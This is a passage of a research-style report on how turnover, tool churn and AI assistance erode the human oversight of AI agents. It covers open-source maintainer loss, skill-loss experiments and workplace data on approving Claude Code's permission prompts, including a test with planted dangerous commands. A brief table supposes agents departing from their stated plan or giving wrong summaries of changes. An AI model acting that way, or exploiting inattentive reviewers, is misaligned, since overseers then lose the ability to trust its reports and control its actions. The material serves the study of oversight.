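Developers who have been silent for a year may also just be on a long break. Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year limit and found that 18% of core developers had at some point been silent for longer and then returned. In a study of 18 projects, cited by Nourry and colleagues, Calefato and colleagues estimated that developers who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. The 90% therefore includes some people who were only away temporarily, so it is a poor guide to how often knowledge is lost for good.

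In the 2019 study, the "not recovered" projects, which never gained a new core developer, still received a median of 126 further changes from people who each knew only a small part of the code. Such a project might be worse for an overseer than one that has obviously stopped, because new versions keep coming out and nobody involved understands the whole.

The full title of the 2024 paper calls it a "myth" that losing core developers is a critical issue. Its results suggest the opposite, since nearly all of the projects lost their core developers and almost three quarters of those projects never found a replacement. The title would make sense if the projects had continued without trouble, but the paper has no evidence of that, and according to its introduction, such losses can seriously affect development.

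In both studies, most first losses of core developers came early in a project's life. In the 2019 study, 59% happened within two years of the project's start, and in the 2024 study, 70% happened within three. Much of agent infrastructure is about that age, as MCP turned two only in November 2026. The findings differ on which projects recover. In the popular sample, projects that recovered were younger when they lost their core developers than projects that didn't, while in the broad sample they were older.

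### Who takes over

Avelino and colleagues found that among popular projects that recovered after losing their core developers, 86% needed only one new core developer, and 64% recovered within a year. In nearly half of the recovered projects, at least one of the new core developers had never contributed before the old ones left.

They also surveyed 33 of these rescuers. Just over half said they stepped in because they used the software themselves, and one said he was the only other contributor and so "the only person capable of keeping it alive". The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the only people who could grant it had vanished.

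This is fairly encouraging for firms that depend on an open-source agent framework, since they employ people with the motive and skills to take it over. Today's coding agents can also explain an unfamiliar program, which the rescuers in 2019 had to work out for themselves. But these agents can only explain what the code does. If the previous maintainer blocked a folder because of an incident she never wrote down, the code won't contain the reason.

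A recovery also tends to leave the project where it started, with one person who understands it.

### Whether departures cause faults

If departing developers take important knowledge with them, the code they leave behind should develop more bugs. Foucault and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect in five open-source projects, including Jenkins, which automates software testing, and Rails, a framework for building websites. They divided each project into modules and compared a module's bugs per line of code with how much work newcomers, leavers and long-term members had done on it. They concluded that people joining and leaving a project harm its quality.

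In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with four other programs for extracting data from project histories. A program's data supported the original conclusion if it showed a clear positive link between newcomers' work and bugs in at least three of the five projects. The original data showed this link in four projects. Data from one of the new programs showed it in three, but data from the other three programs showed it in only two.

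The causes of the disagreement were mundane. For example, two of the programs recognised Python files by the ending `.py`, which several files in the Ansible project lacked, so the programs missed most of the modules. The same study repeated two other well-known analyses, and unlike the finding about turnover, their main conclusions held whichever program was used.

The confidence intervals that Hoess and colleagues report raise a more basic doubt. The original link was between bugs and newcomers' work. The original data show a clear positive link in four of the five projects, but they show the same for long-term members' work. Work by people who were about to leave has no clear link with bugs in any of the five, so it may simply be that busy modules have more bugs, whoever works on them.

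Ferreira and colleagues studied 174 projects and found that those with higher turnover were slower to resolve bugs and other reported problems. This seems easier to believe, since someone new to the code needs longer to find a fault. But a project's decline could cause both slow repair and high turnover. It is still unclear from these studies whether departures make software more faulty, and none of them examined whether users became worse at noticing the faults.

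### Reviewers as a reserve of knowledge

The truck factor counts only the knowledge of people who write code, but many projects have someone else review each change before accepting it. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference reviewers' knowledge makes in five large projects, including the Rust programming language and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. It counted a file as at risk if no more than one active developer knew it.

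Counting reviewers as well as authors as people who know a file reduced the average share of files at risk from 80% to 33%. In Kubernetes, the share fell from 77% to 26%.

The second figure is probably too optimistic, because anyone who commented on a file, asked for a change or approved one counted as knowing the file. A developer who approved a change in ten seconds got the same credit as one who spent an hour on it. The researchers left out changes to 100 or more files at once, since nobody could read those properly. The true risk probably lies between the two figures.

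They then tested different ways of choosing reviewers by replacing one reviewer in each of more than 80,000 past reviews. Choosing the people who had written most of the code increased the number of files at risk by 26%, because reviews went to the same few experts. Choosing the people who would learn the most increased it by 72%, because many of them were passing contributors who soon left and took their new knowledge with them.

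The best compromise assigned a change to an expert with time to spare if several people already knew the files, and otherwise to someone less involved with them who was likely to stay. In the simulation, this reduced the number of files at risk by 28%, slightly increased reviewers' expertise and spread the work more evenly. A firm could choose reviewers for its agents' permission rules in the same way, so that at least two people who expect to stay have read each rule. The simulation assumes that reviewers read attentively, so the firm would have to make sure they did.

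### Maintainers of agent infrastructure

There don't seem to be any published truck factors for the main agent frameworks, though anyone could compute them from the frameworks' public histories. The closest measurement is in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), which tracks how many of a framework's early contributors returned to contribute.

Microsoft's Agent Framework kept 69% of its founding group. More than half of the group worked for Microsoft, and the study attributes the high figure to a managed engineering effort rather than to volunteers' enthusiasm. Paid staff have a good reason to stay, but their employer can move them all to another project at once, so a truck factor of ten offers less protection if all ten have the same manager.

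AutoGPT, one of the first popular AI agents, kept few of its early contributors. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* suggests this was because AutoGPT came out before safeguards such as limits on endless loops and checkpoints for human approval were common. It also became famous within weeks, so many early contributors may just have been curious. The study left LangGraph, a popular framework from the makers of LangChain, out of this comparison because it had only 13 early contributors, too few for a reliable percentage. That small number also suggests that very few people may know a framework's original design.

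*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports how recently developers had updated 8,060 MCP servers, which the researchers collected from six online directories between July and September 2025. Developers had updated 40.9% of the servers in the previous 90 days and another 37.2% within the past year. The remaining 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year.

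But *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) dates MCP's launch to 25 November 2024, less than ten months before the collection ended, so no server written for MCP could have been inactive for over a year. Some of the projects may have existed before MCP, but Guo and colleagues also describe a filter that should have removed any project without a change in the past 12 months. The 21.9% figure therefore looks unreliable, and it would be wrong to quote it as the share of abandoned MCP servers.

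The filtering may be more informative, since the researchers discarded 52% of the servers they first collected as empty placeholders, unchanged copies, abandoned projects and the like. An overseer who finds a server in a directory can't assume that anybody maintains it.

A server with no recent code changes may still have a maintainer who is satisfied with it and answers questions the same day. To distinguish such servers from abandoned ones, researchers would need to know who had left. Tounoussi and colleagues have published much of the data for this, including more than nine million commits (recorded changes) and 620,000 code reviews from MCP servers and the projects that use them. They don't calculate truck factors, but other researchers could use the data to do so.

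Departures can also lead to more tooling churn, and churn to more departures. If the only maintainer of a server leaves, firms that use it have to switch to another and learn its tools. And when a company announces a successor to a framework, developers may abandon the old one, as they did Flash.

### AI-written contributions and maintainers' time

Maintainers now also have to deal with a growing number of pull requests, or proposed changes, that people produce with AI. AI has made pull requests much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to review each one before merging it into the project. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares the result in its title to a DDoS attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests.

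The researchers took 294 widely used projects, used their records from 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI use, and compared the prediction with what happened:

| | Pull requests, compared with prediction | Share merged, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | +6.9% | −3.5% |
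| People who contributed only once | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The increase came to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project on average, but some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, a tool for searching and displaying logs, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. About 95% of the extra pull requests came from people who contributed more than once, which doesn't fit the complaint that the problem is mostly strangers who submit one change and never return.

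Maintainers merged roughly four in ten of the strangers' changes, when they would have been expected to merge about half. The changes may have been worse, or maintainers may have become stricter. The study didn't identify which changes people had written with AI, and it had no comparison group, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that happened to these projects in 2025. The number of reported bugs and requests fell by 8%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

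The evidence for exhaustion comes from posts on blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors, rather than from measurements of how many hours maintainers worked or how many quit. One mentor on the list reported that several Python groups were "taking the year off due to burnout". These posts may overrepresent exhaustion, since people who are coping well have less reason to post.

How projects respond may matter more in the long run. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, ended a six-year scheme that paid people for finding security flaws, after the share of valid reports fell to about 5%. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close suspicious submissions without reviewing them. Only 34% said they were likely to rotate the sorting of submissions among more people or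 invite the community to help, which would also spread knowledge of the code.

Turning away outside contributors saves time now, but newcomers helped rescue nearly half of the projects that recovered in the 2019 study. It also takes away a way for newcomers to learn. One mentor recalled being able to tell from a patch what its author had misunderstood, and complained that AI now hides those gaps. A project that has trouble spotting promising beginners will find it harder to replace maintainers who leave.

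### How organisations forget

Researchers in economics and management have studied a similar loss in factories under the name of organisational forgetting. Workers usually need fewer hours for each ship or aircraft as a firm gains experience. If experience lasted forever, a firm that slowed production and then started again would pick up where it left off. The usual test lets some of it fade:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + units built last month

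If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, in the Second World War. It estimated λ, the share of experience a yard kept from one month to the next, at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would have kept about 3% of its experience.

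The effect on output is much smaller than that figure suggests. By a common rule of thumb, each doubling of experience cuts the hours per ship by 20%. A yard that loses a quarter of its experience would then need about 10% more hours for its next ship, and one that loses half would need 25% more.

Later work found slower forgetting. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used better shipyard data to estimate a loss of roughly 4% to 6% of experience a month, which leaves about half to three fifths after a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found a similar loss for Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, about 39% a year, or a half-life of 17 months. The first estimate for the shipyards implied a half-life of less than two and a half months, so quoting it alone probably makes organisations look far more forgetful than they are.

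These rates are hard to apply to teams that oversee agents because they combine several kinds of loss. Lockheed laid off experienced workers when orders fell (departures), those who stayed had less practice (skill atrophy), and what they had learned from the original airliner carried over only partly to a later version (obsolescence). In the shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple found no clear sign that worker turnover explained the loss. Manufacturers can also measure forgetting by counting the hours per aircraft, whereas when an overseer forgets something and misses a fault, nobody counts it unless the fault does visible harm.

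Engineers who investigate software failures do work closer to an overseer's. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund et al., 2025) reports interviews with ten of them at a national space research centre, whose flight-software department supports about 15 missions, and five at other organisations where failures are costly. Even there, people mostly learned from failures informally, and some failures kept recurring. The engineers blamed a lack of time, weak enforcement of procedures, colleagues who left, and scattered documentation. The sample is small, and two of the ten at the space centre co-wrote the study, but these engineers have unusually strong reasons to remember what went wrong.

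Their last two complaints make each other worse, because a departure does more damage when the leaver's reasons are hard to find. An engineer who makes a temporary exception to an agent's permissions could write the reason and an end date in the same file as the rule. This would take her a minute, and her successor would see the note when reading the rule, even without knowing it existed.

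## Experiments on learning and losing skills when machines do the work

An engineer who stays with her firm can still become a worse inspector if an AI assistant does the work that would have taught her a new tool or kept her in practice. Researchers have begun to test how much people learn when they work with an assistant. Most of these tests have used students, and most have run in sessions of about an hour.

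### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the situation closest to hers. They had 52 programmers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Trio is for asynchronous work, where a program does other things while it waits for something. One program was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. The other fetched records and had to handle missing ones.

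All the participants had used Python for more than a year, and over half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of 26. Everyone could search the web, and one group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI, which was closer to inspecting code than to programming. Its 14 questions asked them to find errors, work out what code did and explain concepts, but not to write code, because anyone can fix syntax with a quick search.

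The group with the assistant averaged about 50% and the group without it about 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but they must mean percentage points, since 50 is about 25% less than 67. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored lower than about 77% of the people without it.

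The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. The group without AI made a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of its errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Debugging is also the part of the quiz most like finding a fault in an agent's work. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

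A quiz taken minutes later can't measure what people would remember the following month. The assistant was also an older chat model, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm because they leave people with even less to do.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
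|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

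The twelve people who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged 33%, while the twelve who used it to understand Trio averaged 69%, about the same as the group with no assistant. People who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

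But people chose these patterns themselves. Stronger programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and might have scored well however they used the assistant. Anthropic says in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish cause. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could move its average a lot.

Experiments that assign people a way of using AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments. In four of them, steering learners towards using AI to understand the material raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included a tutor that withheld answers and a requirement to take notes. In the fifth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. In the sixth, students learned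 no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT.

The way people use AI seems to affect what they learn, though advice on how to use it doesn't always work. A manager could instead require people to explain the result. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a programming course that permitted AI but interviewed students about their code. Their exam scores were within about two percentage points of those from earlier semesters, slightly lower in one comparison and slightly higher in the others. Each semester had different students, so this is weak evidence that the interviews protected learning.

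### Checking code that a machine wrote

A coding agent edits files itself, while a chat assistant leaves people to put the program together. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code from memory and extended the game with only the chatbot to help.

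The agent's users built more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were slightly better at extending the game because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, they did worse at extending it.

Even students who reviewed the agent's edits scored lower on average than those who had used the chatbot. Students who approved changes file by file at least some of the time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sometimes let changes through by just typing the next request, but the careful reviewers also had stronger backgrounds. Students still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its work despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

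*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested directly whether people could find faults. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

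| Code the participant checked | Faults missed | Estimated time per fault found | Marks that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 11.5% | 33 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the assistant | 20% | 42 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 33.1% | 87 seconds | 12.7% |

On these small tasks, the assistant cut programming time by ten minutes and added only half a minute of checking afterwards, but participants missed more faults. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

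Many overseers will be closer to the table's last row, because an agent working alone gives them code they have never seen. The participants couldn't run the programs, which made the task harder than real debugging. Other conditions made it easier, since they knew the faults were there, which a real inspector doesn't, and each program was only one method long.

Some experiments found no harm. Oertel and colleagues cite two, with 15 and 21 people, in which AI assistance made no major difference to how well people understood the code. Those samples are too small to rule out an effect of the size that Shen and Tamkin found. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's results in a game but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it.

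### Tests after a delay

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) asked 55 beginners to complete three short programs in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%), but lower on ten questions about the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and when tested again two days later (39% against 52%).

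Both groups forgot little, and at about the same rate. The students with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place, which is failed skill formation rather than atrophy. Answering the same questions twice probably helped both groups remember, so the results may understate how much people normally forget in two days. Some questions also concerned details of the submitted code, which students who had not written it would struggle to recall.

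Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with a different task. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, although that result is less certain (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group, but nobody did in the second session. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

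Study time explains part of the disagreement. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group studied for about 16 minutes and the others for 24. In the essay experiment, both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. If an overseer uses the time an assistant saves to study the tool, she may end up more skilled, but a firm under pressure will probably give her more tools to oversee.

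Time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups spent almost the same amount of time on the tasks. The kind of help matters too. In the essay experiment, most students who used AI had it explain things, and only 9% simply had it do the work. Graders rated their essays far above the control group's in the first session, but no better a week later, when they had to write alone.

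### When AI teaches well

Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes combined, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments tested systems that researchers had adapted for teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025), listed in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), found that an AI tutor outperformed active learning in a university physics class. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. They also found that a version designed to give hints reduced the harm.

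The results for programming are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had not when they could use it in the exam. They scored 0.06 lower when the exam barred AI, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A firm that tests its overseers while they use AI assistants could therefore see excellent results but learn little about what they can do alone.

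An unaided test is arguably too strict for tasks like looking up where a log is stored, because overseers will have assistants when they inspect real agents. That objection is weaker when an overseer has to decide whether the assistant itself is wrong, or when the assistant shares a blind spot with the agent it is helping her inspect, because her own understanding is then the only independent check.

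Experience may determine who benefits from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and later tested them without it. The senior lawyers had improved, but the junior ones had not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was good in the drafts and remember it. If engineers are similar, durable knowledge would help them learn new tools from an assistant, while engineers without that knowledge would get the work done but learn little. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more background knowledge understood their code better, with or without the agent. That pattern did not appear in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

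Few researchers have used AI to teach the tools that overseers need. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people learned Claude Code from Claude Code. Their average self-rated skill rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. Their rating for setting up hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, rose from 1.96 to 3.04. *Prompt Coach* (2026) reports that 15 professional developers wrote better prompts after an hour with an AI tutor. Neither study had a comparison group, and self-ratings are a poor guide to whether someone could spot a badly written hook.

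The earlier upkeep example assumed that an assistant could cut relearning from three hours to one with no loss of understanding. These experiments suggest a much smaller saving. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took 22 minutes instead of about 25, a saving of 12%, though they may have been quick learners anyway. In the essay experiment, students with AI learned about a quarter more in the same time. If learning grows in proportion to time, they could have learned as much as the others in 22% less time.

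| Assumed saving in relearning time | Hours a year for 200 interfaces, one-year half-life |
|---|---|
| None | 416 |
| 12%, as in the Trio experiment | 366 |
| 22%, as in the essay experiment | 326 |
| Two-thirds, as the earlier example assumed | 139 |

Both experiments used old models, and newer ones may explain things better. Looking up one changed setting is also much quicker than learning a library, so the larger saving could still be realistic for small changes, though it looks optimistic for a redesign such as AutoGen's.

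### Losing a skill through disuse

Skill atrophy calls for a different test. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out the comparison researchers would need to make, between a person's unaided decisions after a period of using AI and the decisions the same person would have made without ever using it. Nobody can observe both, so a good study needs a comparison group.

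Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had one. They tested adults on fractions, which most people learn at school. In their second experiment, 585 people solved three easy problems alone and then eleven harder ones, for which about half had an AI model that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used it solved 71% of these, and the others 77%. (In the first experiment the gap was 57% to 74%, but the rules for excluding participants had probably left more weak solvers in the AI group.)

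People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. As with Trio, people chose how to use the assistant, although all the groups had started with similar scores.

The result seems to reflect a loss of practice and motivation more than a loss of skill, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practised on eleven problems, and people used to instant answers may put in less effort when the answers stop. The effect might therefore disappear after a few problems. The researchers also relied on participants not to use other AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people asked not to use AI used it anyway.

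During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose results appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the system.

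| | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenomas found in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded. If AI was the cause, about one in every 17 patients examined had an adenoma that these doctors would previously have found but now missed.

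But this was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else could have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections published by other doctors. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of their inspection. And neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

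The last of the published objections is not decisive, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in their detection. The objection about differences between patients is stronger, because once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may not be typical.

Even if the fall is real, three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen might instead look less carefully when it is missing. An overseer could do the same when an agent's usual safety warnings are switched off. A reminder might fix this inattention, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

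AI may also help doctors who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with computer-aided detection had better results in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

### Which skills fade first

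Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

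The study compared different skills in the same pilots rather than testing them before and after years of automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots were also better placed to keep their skills than most overseers, because regulations require them to practise, while engineers face no comparable requirement to read logs by hand.

An equivalent overseer could still type shell commands fluently and navigate a dashboard, but would lose track of what an agent has changed or fail to notice that a log has stopped recording. Her fluency could mislead her and her manager because it is the part of the skill that other people can see.

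Research on other tasks has produced similar results. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles about people who had gone without practice. After more than a year, average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people had before the break. Mental skills faded more than physical ones, and skills that depend on accuracy faded more than those that depend on speed. Inspecting an agent is mental work that depends on accuracy. But much of this research concerns people who had learned a task fairly recently, and someone with years of practice would probably lose less.

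### Relearning a tool that has changed

People usually relearn material faster than they first learned it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the classic measurement in 1885, using himself as the subject. A month after memorising lists of meaningless syllables, he needed about a fifth less time to memorise them again. People save more time when the material makes sense to them, so an engineer who returns to a familiar log format after a year should catch up quickly.

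That head start depends on the format staying the same. For example, three engineers might have to read MCP traffic after the July 2026 revision. One who had read it by hand every week until then would have to learn where the new identifiers were, but her diagnostic skills would still be sharp. A second, who had learned the old version well but then let an assistant read the traffic for a year, would have to learn the same new facts with rusty diagnostic skills. Some of what came back to her first would also be wrong, such as the habit of searching for a session identifier. A third, who had only ever asked an assistant what the traffic meant, would have no old habits to unlearn, but he would have to learn diagnosis from scratch.

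A list of what changed would give all three engineers the new facts, but it would do little to improve the other two engineers' ability to diagnose problems. People seem to learn diagnosis partly by making mistakes and fixing them, as Shen and Tamkin's control group did. Each time a tool changes, an assistant makes it easier to skip that practice, because it can supply both the new facts and the diagnosis in one answer.

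The experiments suggest that an overseer could let the assistant find settings and summarise release notes, but reconstruct some incidents herself before reading its explanation. An hour of this practice a week is about 50 hours a year, or about an eighth of the 416 hours of upkeep in the earlier example. Nobody appears to have tested whether an hour a week is enough, or whether practice on one tool protects the ability to find faults in the next.

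The studies so far have changed how much help people get but kept the tools the same, so they can't separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of churn. Researchers could separate the two by teaching people to inspect an agent through one tool, some with an assistant and some without, and then replacing the tool with a new version. They would time how long each group took to catch up, and they would plant faults to see who noticed them.

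## What happens when people supervise agents at work

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on people who oversee agents for a living. The workplace evidence consists of interviews, usage records, and a large test in which people approved or refused an agent's commands. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has unusually detailed data but also a commercial interest in the findings. People clearly miss a lot, and there is stronger evidence that inattention and the volume of work are causes than that outdated knowledge is, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

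### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers recruited twelve of the 17 from their own company, Microsoft, because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality. They chose heavy users, reasoning that less experienced people would probably have more trouble with the same problems.

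The developers began their oversight before the agent started work. Some wrote detailed instructions and listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. One couldn't say which model the agent used, because another team had set it up. Developers then drafted a plan with the agent and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and did most of their checking afterwards.

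That checking was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer struggled to make a change as small as a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case it had also changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it could let a fault through |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a description of what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
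| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skim the agent's explanations and summaries of changes | The fault is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
| Trust the agent on an unfamiliar language or library | The developer can't tell good code from plausible code |

The last shortcut is the closest to what churn might cause. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". An overseer whose tool has just changed may also be judging by appearances. Knowing the old version helps her, but she may not realize how unfamiliar the new one is, whereas the Go developer knew they were new to the language.

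The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They didn't check the developers' work for missed faults, so the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them.

### What people approve

Usage records show that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

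But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all prompts. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, researchers have to see how those people respond to a dangerous one.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

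Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. More careful people might do much better, but even if they caught five times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still catch fewer than the automated check.

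People do seem to push back on plans. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also leaves more room for disagreement about taste or priorities, so the two rates don't measure how well people detect danger.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

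### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between starting the agent and its next stop.)

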